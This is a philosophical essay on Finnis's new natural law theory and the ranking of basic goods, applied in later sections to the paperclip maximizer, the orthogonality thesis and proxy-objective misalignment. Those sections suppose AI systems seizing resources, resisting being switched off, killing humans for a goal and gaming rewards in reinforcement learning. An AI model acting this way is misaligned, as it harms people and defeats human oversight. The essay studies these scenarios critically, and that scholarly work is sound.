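Koons's example proves more or less depending on what "harmony with God's will" includes. If it means doing what is right, acting against it is always wrong, and Grisez and colleagues already hold that a right action for any basic good is superior to every wrong one. They would say that acting rightly takes priority, not religion as one good among seven. Their good of religion covers peace with gods or with some nontheistic source of meaning, and they think people can pursue it badly, by trying to bring that source into line with immoral desires. Religion in that broad sense should not take priority in every choice. The example shows a ranking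 among the basic goods only if harmony with God also takes priority when both options are permissible, so that an extra hour of prayer is always better than an hour with a lonely friend. If Koons replied that God may want the visit more than the prayer, he would again be giving priority to doing what God wants, whichever good that serves.

Koons offers two possible grounds for other rankings. The first is that a nearly perfect instance of one good is better, other things being equal, than a barely existing instance of another, as excellent painting is better than mediocre singing. Excellent singing would also be better than mediocre painting, so this ranks neither good as a whole below the other. The second is that reality itself has levels, with supernatural life above natural life and intellectual life above the life of the senses. This would rank whole categories of good, and it is much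 harder to accept for anyone who doesn't already believe that reality has such levels.

### Whether personal priorities are arbitrary too

If the goods have no ranking, the scholar's private decision to put knowledge first might seem as arbitrary as the public claim that knowledge is best. Koons makes a version of this objection. Finnis's school lets feelings and commitments guide people where reason cannot rank the options. Koons answers that feelings guide people only as evidence that something is good for them, and that if no option is better than another, a stronger attraction to one is not evidence of anything. Feelings also conflict, since the option that attracts someone most today may not be the one they will regret least. Finnis and George say that an earlier commitment can make a later choice irrational, but Finnis also allows people to change their priorities, and a commitment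 that people can cancel whenever they like does not bind them.

The objection about commitments is a good one, and the fifth requirement, fidelity, answers only part of it by forbidding people to abandon commitments lightly. But the scholar's priorities don't need to rest on a claim about which good is better, because a choice can be reasonable even when reason doesn't settle it. Finnis gives the example of a community setting a speed limit. Reason alone can't determine whether the limit should be higher than ten miles an hour, and he sees no rational objection to a community that chose ten and accepted the drawbacks. Once a community has decided, however, its members have a standard for judging who drove negligently.

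A scholar who puts knowledge first in her own life is in the same position as the community. She has to choose some way of life, and she can do so without claiming anything about the value of friendship. Her preference would be arbitrary if she ranked knowledge above friendship for everybody, because there is no reason for that ranking.

### Chappell's reasons for leaving

Chappell's criticism carries some weight because she once held new natural law theory. She read *Natural Law and Natural Rights* in about 1996, and it shaped her views for the next twelve years. She defended her own version of the theory in a book, then moved away from all moral theories. She still thinks that if any moral theory were tenable, it would be new natural law theory, virtue ethics or a blend of the two.

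Chappell left the theory mainly because she distrusts neat systems and does not think tidiness is a reason to expect an ethical theory to be true. She also doubts that ordinary people think of their motives in the theory's terms, and she asks who is supposed to live by it. Neither worry favours a hierarchy of goods. She quotes with approval Bernard Williams and David Wiggins, who describe human concerns as highly varied, often incommensurable, and not ordered by any secret principle, which puts her further from Koons and McInerny on this point than Finnis is.

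Her more specific doubts are about the list in step 1. She asks why it has seven entries, and why each individual person or work of art shouldn't be a separate basic good. If philosophers can reduce human motives to seven kinds, she sees no obvious reason not to reduce them to one, such as happiness. She also thinks people plainly pursue pleasure for its own sake, yet most of the school leaves it off the list. Some members include marriage, although she thinks people plainly marry for further reasons. This makes her suspect that they have arranged the list to get the moral conclusions they want.

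Grisez and colleagues answer some of this in their 1987 paper. They treat perfect happiness as an imaginable state in which a person would want nothing further, and deny that it is a further reason for acting that lies behind the basic goods. They regard enjoyment as only a part of the goods that people enjoy. Both answers depend on their own account of what a reason is, so neither is likely to persuade someone who thinks "because it's fun" is a complete reason.

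The second requirement depends on how the basic goods are listed. Because the school later combined aesthetic experience with knowledge, a physicist who despises all music and painting devalues an entire basic good on the 1980 list but only part of one on the 1987 list. It would be odd if Finnis's revision made the physicist's attitude more reasonable. The requirement is safer if it protects every real form of flourishing, however philosophers group them.

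### Exaggeration without a scale

Finnis appears to forbid people to weigh basic goods wrongly after arguing that the goods share no common scale. Exaggerating a good sounds like giving it too much weight, and discounting it sounds like giving it too little. But if knowledge and friendship share no scale, neither has a correct weight relative to the other, and it is hard to see how anyone could make either mistake.

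A person can exaggerate one good without assigning weights to any of them, by refusing to recognize the others. Grisez and colleagues say that in immoral choices generally, a part of what practical reason recommends guides the action "just as if the part were by itself the whole". One of their examples is a reader who finds a new novel on a library's reserve shelf, throws away the six-month waiting list attached to it, and takes the book home. The reader gets the same real benefit as an honest borrower, but wrongly acts as if nothing else were at stake. One can see this fault without knowing how much a novel is worth compared with living fairly among neighbours.

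For the second requirement, this means that people exaggerate knowledge when they treat it as all there is to human flourishing. That is a mistake about what is good, and we can recognize it without measuring goods on a scale. The contemptuous scholar and the parent who forbids all play are such clear cases because each treats some other good as no good at all.

The answer does not cover everything that Finnis's wording forbids. Suppose a man agrees that friendship is good but holds that the smallest gain in knowledge is always worth more than any friendship, whoever the friends are. Finnis surely wants to say that he discounts friendship, but the man has not refused to recognize it. Although friendship makes very little difference to what he does, he still treats it as a good, since he visits friends when he has nothing to study.

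Finnis can also object that the man asserts a ranking where there is none. If no common measure ranks knowledge and friendship, the claim that either is better in general is unfounded, however large or small the supposed difference. This explains how someone can exaggerate or discount a good without a scale, but only if the argument from incommensurability succeeds. The charge that the man refuses to recognize a good needs only the premise that friendship really is good.

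Koons's limited comparability would give "exaggerate" something closer to its ordinary meaning. He thinks every value has diminishing returns, so the tenth hour of play in a day is worth much less than the first hour of work, and the tenth hour of work much less than the first hour of play. If so, someone who gave up a close friendship to add a footnote to an already excellent book would be overvaluing the footnote. Finnis can say that this person makes no reasonable allowance for friendship. It is harder for him to explain why the allowance is too small, because he holds that without a scale, an instruction to balance can mean only conscientiously keeping all the relevant factors in mind and then choosing.

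### If some ranking is true

If McInerny is right that contemplation is objectively the highest good, a general preference for it would have a reason and so would not be arbitrary. The ban on arbitrary preference would even count against some people Finnis defends, because anyone who insisted that play was as good as contemplation would be undervaluing contemplation. But the ban would still forbid ignoring any basic good. Health and friendship would still be worth having for their own sake, and a contemplative who was indifferent to other people's illnesses would still be unreasonable. Even if he was right to rank contemplation highest, he would exaggerate its value if he treated it as the only good.

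Less of Finnis's requirement would hold under the order of goods that Coyle finds in Aquinas. If health and knowledge are instruments of happiness, the part that forbids treating them as instruments would be wrong. But they are necessary instruments, so nobody could reasonably treat them as worthless.

Koons's strong preferability would leave the lower goods with real worth but very little influence on choices. If harmony with God took priority whenever it was at stake, friendship could decide only between options that were equal in that respect. A believer who thought such ties almost never happened could sincerely call friendship good yet hardly ever act for its sake. How far a ranking weakens the requirement therefore depends less on which good is at the top than on whether that good always takes priority. A parent who thinks contemplation is better than play, but not that it must always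 take priority, still has no reason to tell a child that play is worthless.

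## The paperclip maximizer judged by the requirement

The second requirement forbids arbitrary preferences among the basic goods. On the narrowest reading, the paperclip maximizer doesn't violate it, because paperclips are not a basic good. A machine that turns a hospital into paperclips has not ranked one basic good above another, such as knowledge above life.

Finnis's requirement, in its full wording, forbids ranking basic goods arbitrarily, leaving one out of account, and building a life on things that are not basic goods. Either of the last two might describe the machine's fault, as might an objection drawn from the 1987 paper Finnis wrote with Grisez and Boyle, that the goal has no point. That paper is about human action, so any verdict on a machine extends its ideas to a case it does not discuss.

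### Overvaluing a useful thing

People want paperclips to hold papers together, and they want the papers for work, study or household accounts. Paperclips therefore seem to be an instrumental good, like prizes and money. Grisez and colleagues treat winning the same way, because someone who enters a contest is always more interested in what winning will bring than in winning itself. A machine that makes paperclips for their own sake would then resemble a miser, who treats money as an end in itself.

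The paperclip maximizer resembles a miser at first. A stationery company that kept making paperclips after everyone had enough would be overvaluing an instrumental good. But the maximizer continues when there are no papers left and no people to use the paperclips. A paperclip is then a piece of bent wire with no use, so it is not an instrumental good either. The objective function doesn't include the usefulness that the word "paperclip" suggests. If the programmers had specified the same shape without naming it, the machine would have behaved identically, and nobody would have compared it to a miser.

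The machine uses energy, raw materials, computing power and control over its surroundings as instruments. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, notes that such aims resemble Rawls's primary goods. The machine does not overvalue them, and in this respect it is more reasonable than many people. A miser, for example, keeps gathering money after forgetting what it was for. Armstrong says that an AI accumulating power and resources would stop if it found a better way to reach its goal.

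### A goal with no point

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he replies that he just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would look for something that made the mud desirable. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he wants something to call his own. Anscombe thinks that without some such answer we can't make sense of his wanting it. He may be mistaken about the mud, but the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", as *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her. He could be wrong that mud will cure his rheumatism, and the answer would still make sense because health is a real good.

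In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, but not in order to hear music or news. Together with his belief that a certain knob works the radio, this disposition produces action just as a desire would. Quinn denies that it gives him any reason to turn the radio on.

The paperclip maximizer is more like Quinn's man than Anscombe's. Further questions might bring out what Anscombe's man sees in the mud, but the machine's programmers wrote a rule that scores paperclips, and nothing else explains its goal. Someone might object that Quinn's man lacks a reason only because he feels no attraction to radios, and that a person who longed for paperclips would have some reason to make them. Even if that is right, it wouldn't give a machine without feelings a reason to make them.

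Grisez and colleagues have a general account of what is missing. They take the first principle of practical reasoning, that good is to be done and pursued, to work like the law of noncontradiction. Under that law, people must resolve a contradiction once they find it, though the law doesn't determine which beliefs are true and people can still contradict themselves. Similarly, under the practical principle, people must drop a course of action once they find that it is pointless. An action has a point if the person does it ultimately for some benefit, meaning a particular share in a basic good. People act pointlessly when they go over and over what they should have done though no decision depends on it, or when they keep up a habit that no longer does them any good. People with such a habit may even think "It's silly to keep on doing this, but ...".

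The machine's output resembles a habit that has outlasted its purpose. The first crates of paperclips presumably did somebody some good, but by the ten-billionth ton nobody benefits. A clerk would feel foolish if he found himself still making paperclips for an office that had closed. The machine continues because its objective function doesn't include what the paperclips are for.

Immoral actions usually satisfy this principle, because it requires only that a person start from at least one basic good and follow it through to some benefit. Grisez and colleagues describe someone who takes revenge and tells himself that it will discourage future provocations, or that it would be unjust to let the other person get away with the offence. Revenge will also calm his hurt feelings, which gives him a small share in the real good of inner peace. Such action realizes "some fragment (though mutilated)"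 of human fulfilment, so it isn't pointless.

The paperclip maximizer fails a test that a vengeful murderer passes. This suggests that the two belong in different categories, not that the maximizer is worse. Grisez and colleagues classify some clever behaviour as not rationally motivated, such as a three-year-old's raid on the cookie jar. A feeling supplies the child's goal, and the child reaches it by "an intelligent causal process", choosing tools and steps, without understanding the goal as a reason for acting. They admit that their earlier work confused behaviour like this with rational action, because the intelligence involved makes the two look alike. The paperclip maximizer pursues its goal in the same way as the child, but is far more capable.

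Anscombe's example belongs to the tradition called the guise of the good. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, defines this as the thesis that people can want or pursue something only if, and because, it seems good to them in some respect. Bernard Williams objected that going from wanting a thing to thinking it good takes an "extra step". If he is right, the man with the saucer of mud is less puzzling than Anscombe supposed. The charge of pointlessness holds either way, because Grisez and colleagues accept that people can act without a reason and deny only that such behaviour is rationally motivated. If Anscombe is right, the machine doesn't want paperclips in the full sense, though it would make just as many.

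### Leaving every basic good out

A pointless goal need not be worrying. A machine that made paperclips from waste rock on an uninhabited asteroid, and was designed to put every effect on human flourishing ahead of its output, would still make pointless paperclips, but its calculations would include every basic good. Bostrom's machine includes none of them, so it does not rank a plan lower for killing everyone.

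The paperclip maximizer does what Finnis calls leaving a good out of account, and we can recognize this without deciding how the goods compare. A shy scholar with no friends still counts friendship as a good in other people's lives, whereas the machine's objective function gives no weight to anyone's friendship. The machine acts as if friendship were worthless, though it probably doesn't think anything about friendship.

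The basic goods can still enter a paperclip maximizer's plans as means. A maximizer that depended on human miners would keep them fed and rested, teach them some metallurgy, and let them play cards in the evening if that reduced accidents. A visitor might find healthy people with friends and hobbies, but the maximizer would stop feeding them once robots cost less than miners. It has the same fault as Finnis's ruler who uses religion as an instrument of statecraft.

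The mine also helps show whether the second requirement adds anything to the obvious complaint that the machine would kill everyone. Most moral theories condemn the killing, as does Finnis's separate requirement to respect every basic good in every act. But in the mine nobody has died yet, and someone who looked only at the miners' present condition might find nothing wrong. Under the second requirement, the plan itself is at fault because it allows for the miners' health and friendships only as long as they raise output. Finnis most harshly accuses people who stunt the lives of those in their care, and a machine that controlled the planet would have power over everybody.

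The maximizer therefore comes under the second requirement because it ignores the basic goods. Pointlessness is a failure that occurs before any question about balancing goods. The asteroid machine is pointless but ignores no good, whereas a machine that pursued only knowledge would have a real point but ignore the other six goods.

### What could fetter a machine's reason

The minimal principle requires only that an action have some point. Grisez and colleagues contrast it with the much stronger requirement that people let only the principles corresponding to the basic goods shape their practical thinking. They regard this as one way of stating the first principle of morality, and they call reason that works this way "unfettered". On their view, to be morally good is to be completely reasonable.

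Feelings are what fetter reason, but people can't manage without them, since they only deliberate about possibilities that appeal to them emotionally and only carry out decisions with some feeling behind them. Satisfying a feeling is at best part of what fulfils a person, so feelings can lead people to narrower goals than reason would. The vengeful man wants to hurt someone because he hates them. He knows that harming people tends to bring more conflict, and that he would never deliberately do it if he weren't angry. But revenge does serve one of reason's own principles, the good of harmony among his feelings and choices, and he fetters reason by acting on that principle and ignoring the others.

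The paperclip maximizer's objective function is the obvious candidate for the role that feeling plays in a person. It supplies a goal without reference to any basic good, the goal is far narrower than human fulfilment, and everything the machine does follows from it. But the vengeful man already knows that peace is good and has to ignore this to act on his anger. The paperclip maximizer has no wider practical knowledge for its objective to suppress, and all of its reasoning has served that objective from the start.

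The nearest human case to the maximizer is a person whose feelings simply determine an action, without any choice. Grisez and colleagues hold that such an action is in itself "neither morally good nor evil". If we put the objective function in place of the feelings, the maximizer isn't immoral either. But its goal is still unreasonable, in the sense that no reasonable person could adopt it as the purpose of a life.

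Grisez and colleagues would probably reach the same verdict by a shorter argument. Their theory presupposes that people can make free choices and that human intelligence can't be reduced to material realities, so they would presumably deny that a computer has any practical reason that could be fettered. Readers who reject those presuppositions can still accept the longer argument.

Immorality could also come from the programmers. In Bostrom's story they make a well-meant mistake, which doesn't fetter anyone's reason. Suppose instead that the team knew their objective was crude but released the machine anyway because they were eager to be first. They would know that the lives they were risking were good, but would have let eagerness narrow their attention, as the vengeful man lets anger narrow his.

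### Self-evident to whom?

Finnis thinks the basic goods are self-evident to people who reflect on the opportunities open to human beings. If he is right, we might expect a machine much more intelligent than any human to notice them too, and to lose interest in paperclips.

The 1987 paper gives a reason to doubt it. Grisez and colleagues hold that insight into self-evident principles requires data. For goods such as life and knowledge, the data are people's natural appetites and emotional responses, which they experience before they understand any good as a reason to act. Children are curious before they can see that knowledge is worth having. For goods such as friendship, the data also include the will's frustrations, as when people find that quarrels keep thwarting their plans. A machine that was never hungry, curious or lonely would lack most of these data.

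A paperclip maximizer would have plenty of data about human nature, including everything people have written about being hungry, curious and lonely. But Finnis holds that facts about human nature can't prove what is good. If he is right, a machine couldn't learn what the basic goods are just by reading such facts. It could predict what people will pursue, and the reasons they give for pursuing it, and still have only theoretical knowledge.

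Grisez and colleagues also write in the 1987 paper that the basic goods have "no proper names attached", so people can act for someone else's health as well as their own. Perhaps a machine could likewise understand health as a good for human beings. But they argue too that every appetite tends toward the fulfilment of whatever has it, so the human will, being a human appetite, tends toward human fulfilment. By that reasoning a machine's will, if it had one, would tend toward the machine's own fulfilment, and it is hard to say what that would be.

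They also hold that everyone who performs rationally guided actions naturally knows the basic practical principles and wills the goods, which would mean that no rational agent could care only about paperclips. This need not contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because by intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will occur on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner.

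He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, an agent could be excellent at planning while lacking some faculty that full understanding requires. The thesis also doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs can never motivate without a desire. It would still hold if beliefs could motivate on their own, provided some standing desire were strong enough to override them.

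Finnis and Bostrom can therefore both be right. The child at the cookie jar shows cleverness without a reason, and Bostrom claims that this sort of cleverness can grow more or less without limit. They would disagree only if enough skill at choosing means produced the ability to judge ends.

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For instance, an agent whose goal was to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this about some goal has to say that a motivated society with huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient machine with that goal. Armstrong sets aside moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, because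 no experiment can currently settle it.

Warnings about AI can rest on a weaker form of the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it roughly as the claim that high capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, whether human welfare or the objective moral good. The possibility that a machine could see the basic goods for itself doesn't refute this claim.

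### Müller and Cannon's challenge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear the paperclip maximizer use two notions of intelligence without noticing. The first premise of the standard argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. This premise concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. The second premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Humans can also reflect on their goals and revise them. A person brought up to make paperclips could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, so Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from wondering too.

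In answer to the possible objection that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough, Müller and Cannon argue that a program with superhuman skill at chess threatens nobody as long as it deals only with the board. It becomes a threat when it can step back and consider the power supply or ways to weaken its opponents. They see no reason why stepping back should end there. An adult playing chess with a small child may also step back, decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

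Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts that the risk argument allows it to have, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also list thoughts that the argument seems to rule out, such as that some goals are better than others and that some things matter more than winning at Go. The division between the lists looks arbitrary to them. Anyone who had the thoughts on the second list would have begun to question an exclusive attachment to one goal, as Finnis thinks a reasonable person does. If Müller and Cannon are right, the ability that makes the machine dangerous might also lead it to question its goal.

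In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would, but replies that reflection needs a standard. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to decide which goal is better, and the one it has at that moment is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

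Häggström gives an entertaining example of an exception. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the same goal. If the captive agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The captive rewrites its goal at once because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

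Häggström answers the two lists by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and concluding that it is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better than breaking one, other things being equal, and an intelligent Go machine would reject the claim that it is. He suggests that humans change their goals more easily than such a machine would partly because they are confused about what they want. The closest human example he can find of the machine's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother.

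Finnis could not accept that meaning of "better". For him, knowledge is good whether or not an agent is aiming at it, and people who reconsider their goals may be noticing real goods they had neglected. The example of the addict supports Finnis's view better than Häggström's. An addict who steals from his mother may know that he is wronging her, but his craving keeps him from acting on that knowledge, whereas the paperclip maximizer has no capacity for guilt.

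Häggström anticipates this disagreement. He says most of his reply fails under what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, under which objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He doubts this but gives it some probability. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular. He had argued that a machine that gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never have been a true paperclip maximizer, but this assumes that such stable goals are possible, which the Tall Order would undermine.

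Finnis's theory supplies the first part of the Tall Order, that the basic goods are objectively good, but not much of the rest. If people know these goods through inclinations they experience, intelligence alone may not be enough to learn them. Knowing the goods also doesn't guarantee acting well. A vengeful man can know that peace is good, will it in a general way, and still take his revenge. So a reader could accept everything in new natural law theory and still have reason to fear a paperclip maximizer.

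### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, concedes to Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering "What ought I to do?" and might write excellent ethics papers. But the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal. A machine whose only final goal is paperclips has no motive to act on its correct answers or to replace its goal with a better one.

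People change their goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, but hunger strikers make this hard to believe. He also suggests, more plausibly, that training may fix an AI system's goals by a process independent of its reasoning, while human goals are open to reasons.

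He also considers moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together with moral realism, this seems to guarantee that a superintelligence would behave well, since it would know the moral truth and so be motivated to act on it. Both views have substantial support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of them accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% toward internalism.

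Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Internalists accept that a professor could teach ethics brilliantly and not care at all about doing right, but they say that when he calls something wrong, he isn't really making a moral judgment. They would say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung rightly finds "not comforting".

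The same limit applies to Anscombe and to Grisez and colleagues. They may be entitled to deny that the machine wants paperclips or that it acts for a reason, but this would change how we describe the machine without changing what it produces.

Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much as possible of a reward its developers define. Developers can use more or less the same method with almost any reward. Systems that learn video games this way sometimes run up the score without playing as intended, and one such system goes round in circles indefinitely. A person who did this would have missed the point of the game. These systems are narrow, though, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence using just any reward. He is also unsure how far the argument extends to systems trained in other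 ways.

### Whether such a machine is likely

Many recent critics accept, at least for argument's sake, that a paperclip maximizer is conceivable but deny that anyone will end up with one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions. It argues that language models already show a good deal of moral understanding and are much less prone than simpler systems to exploit a badly worded goal. This is a fair criticism of the part of Bostrom's story in which the programmers' mistake leads directly to disaster. It is less relevant to motivation, because a system can understand an instruction without caring about it, and the paper accepts that goals may shift to some degree when systems meet new environments.

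*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to study and improve robot behaviour, makes the bolder claim that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, arguing that approaching general intelligence "naturally yields common sense". But language models learn from human writing, and developers usually train them further to give acceptable answers, so their good answers can't show that intelligence alone produced the common sense. The thesis also allows for intelligent systems with good goals, so finding many of them wouldn't rule out one with bad goals, though it might reasonably make people less worried about that possibility.

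*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. On its account, evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This fits the view of Grisez and colleagues that knowledge of the goods begins with natural inclinations. But because the argument relies on an organism's needs, it applies more to human beings than to a machine that didn't evolve and has no body to feed.

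*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align itself with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This argument depends mostly on the AI being a genuine moral agent, and a paperclip maximizer might be very intelligent without being one. The paper itself points out that moral agents can break moral laws, which makes it hard to justify the claim that such an AI will align itself.

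The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that it would probably lose to rivals that pursued power and intelligence directly. The maximizer would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact through every revolution in its understanding of physics, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. The essay concedes that a machine with a crude goal might win once, early on, and then shut out all competition.

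The machines likely to win in the essay's scenario would not have discovered the basic goods. They would value greater intelligence for the sake of still greater intelligence and, according to the essay, would not be kind. General capability of this sort is close to what Finnis calls opportunity or power, which is an instrumental good. Because these machines would overvalue it, they would fit the description of a miser, unlike the paperclip maximizer.

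None of these forecasts depends on the second requirement, and no forecast can be derived from it alone. A machine that counted grains of sand and was indifferent to everything else would fail the requirement just as the paperclip maximizer does, and so would a paperclip maximizer with no power to act. Judging which of these machines is dangerous requires knowing what they can do, what their training has made them pursue, and which intermediate aims would help them.

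The requirement can't restrain the machine either. Grisez and colleagues accept that the first practical principle does not stop even human beings from acting pointlessly. It gives people who notice they are doing so a reason to stop, and the clerk who learns that his office has closed will probably put down the wire. If the maximizer registered that nobody had any use for its paperclips, its plans' scores would not change. But the programmers could have asked what the paperclips were for before they wrote the objective.

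## What happens when one real good is maximized

Suppose the programmers ask what the paperclips are for and decide to score the machine on a basic good instead. The machine then has a goal that a person could reasonably build a life around, but that goal still leaves out the other six basic goods.

### Survival and knowledge

A machine built to maximize the total years lived by everyone now alive would run excellent hospitals. It would also close football pitches, mountain paths and most roads, because each shortens some lives. In winter it would keep people apart to prevent infection. If people turned out to live longest in padded rooms under light sedation, it would put them there.

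This score is narrower than the good it is supposed to represent. For Finnis, life includes bodily health and freedom from pain, but a year in a coma adds as much to the score as a year of hiking. More careful programmers could score only healthy years, which would probably rule out the sedation but would still leave out friendship.

The makers of a knowledge maximizer must decide whose knowledge counts. If facts in the machine's own memory count, it can do without people and fill its storage with the position of every grain of sand. But Finnis's basic goods are human goods, and nobody takes part in knowledge through records that no one will read. If the machine counts only what human beings know, it would keep people alive and well enough to study, give them the rest that studying requires, and allow friendships between colleagues who work better together.

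Finnis allows that a reasonable person can for a while see life as a mere precondition for knowledge, and see friendship as worth having only for sharing knowledge. But a scholar thinking about a child who died soon after birth will see life itself as what matters. The knowledge maximizer never makes that shift, because a child's death changes its score only by the amount the child would have learned.

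### Pleasure

Finnis doesn't count pleasure as a basic good, so a pleasure maximizer is not a third machine of the same sort. He argues for this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. An "experience machine" stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank and provides any experiences the person chooses, but the person must plug in for a lifetime or not at all. Finnis thinks that no sensible person would plug in, even for the experience of discovering an important theorem or sharing a satisfying friendship. He says that people want to live their own lives, not just to feel as if they were living them.

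A powerful enough pleasure maximizer would build the tanks. It would score the feeling of discovery as highly as a discovery, and the feeling is probably easier to produce. The knowledge maximizer would at least need the theorem to be true and the person to understand it. On Finnis's view, the pleasure maximizer overvalues a secondary good and leaves out all seven basic ones, while the survival maximizer pursues one of them.

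Readers who would willingly enter an experience machine won't accept that pleasure isn't a basic good, and Chappell has questioned this claim too. If pleasure is a basic good, the pleasure maximizer belongs with the survival and knowledge maximizers. It still fails Finnis's second requirement, the ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods, because it leaves out every other good.

### Ten years with visitors

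These machines are extreme, but a small decision can show the same fault. Imagine an automated system that runs a nursing home and scores only each resident's expected years of life. It has two plans for one resident. If her friends visit, she can expect to live 10.0 more years. If the system keeps her in isolation, where nobody can infect her, she can expect 10.1:

$$U(\text{visitors}) = 10.0, \qquad U(\text{isolation}) = 10.1$$

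The system chooses isolation. She gains about five weeks and loses ten years of her friends' company. If she had twenty friends instead of two, or if one of the visitors were her husband of fifty years, the scores would still be 10.0 and 10.1.

Finnis can object that the system never considers whether its plan makes reasonable allowance for friendship in the life of someone in its care. He can't object that the friendships outweigh the five weeks, because he denies that life and friendship can be measured on a common scale. The resident might even choose isolation herself, perhaps because she likes solitude or hopes to live long enough to finish a book.

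The system might allow visits if they lengthened her life. Suppose that loneliness is bad for her, so that a few visits do more good through company than harm through infection. Her expected years of life, with $v$ visits a week, might then be:

$$L(v) = 10 + 0.06v - 0.01v^2$$

Her expected remaining life is longest, at 10.09 years, with three visits a week. A fourth weekly visit would reduce it to 10.08 years, so the system allows only three. Over ten years she misses about 520 visits and gains less than four days of life. Because the system allows three visits, her family may well think it understands the value of friendship, but it would end those too if a recorded voice kept up her spirits equally well without carrying germs.

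Counting years is sometimes the right method. Finnis thinks it is reasonable to prefer less damage to more when the damage is to the same good in the same person, for example to prefer stunning someone to wounding them, or wounding them to maiming them. If two medicines differ only in how long they keep the resident alive and well, she would want the system to choose the one that does so longer. The system goes wrong when the options also differ in some other good.

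### Why omitted goods decline

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit some of what a person cares about. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, whose levels are $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$. More of any attribute increases the person's overall satisfaction, $U(s)$. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and raising any attribute raises $C$. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value. A single-good objective is a proxy that depends on one attribute.

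Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the proxy omits friendship, and friendship is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could reduce friendship slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would improve its score, so the state was not final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, depending on how low the floors are and how much the person cares. They illustrate the harmful case with a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall satisfaction is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible overall satisfaction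 is 20, with every attribute at 5.

Suppose the system starts with revenue at 2, engagement at 4, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The designer tells it to maximize the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. Along the way, the total may first rise towards 20. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, overall satisfaction also rises at first and then drops below where it started, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. A designer who checked only the early results would think the system was working.

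Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. If the world changes far enough in any direction, it must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. The first condition tends to hold when attributes have diminishing sensitivity, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

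This is roughly how much the person gains from attribute $i$ for each unit of resources spent on it. If this rate shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the robot eventually gives up things the person badly misses in exchange for gains they hardly notice.

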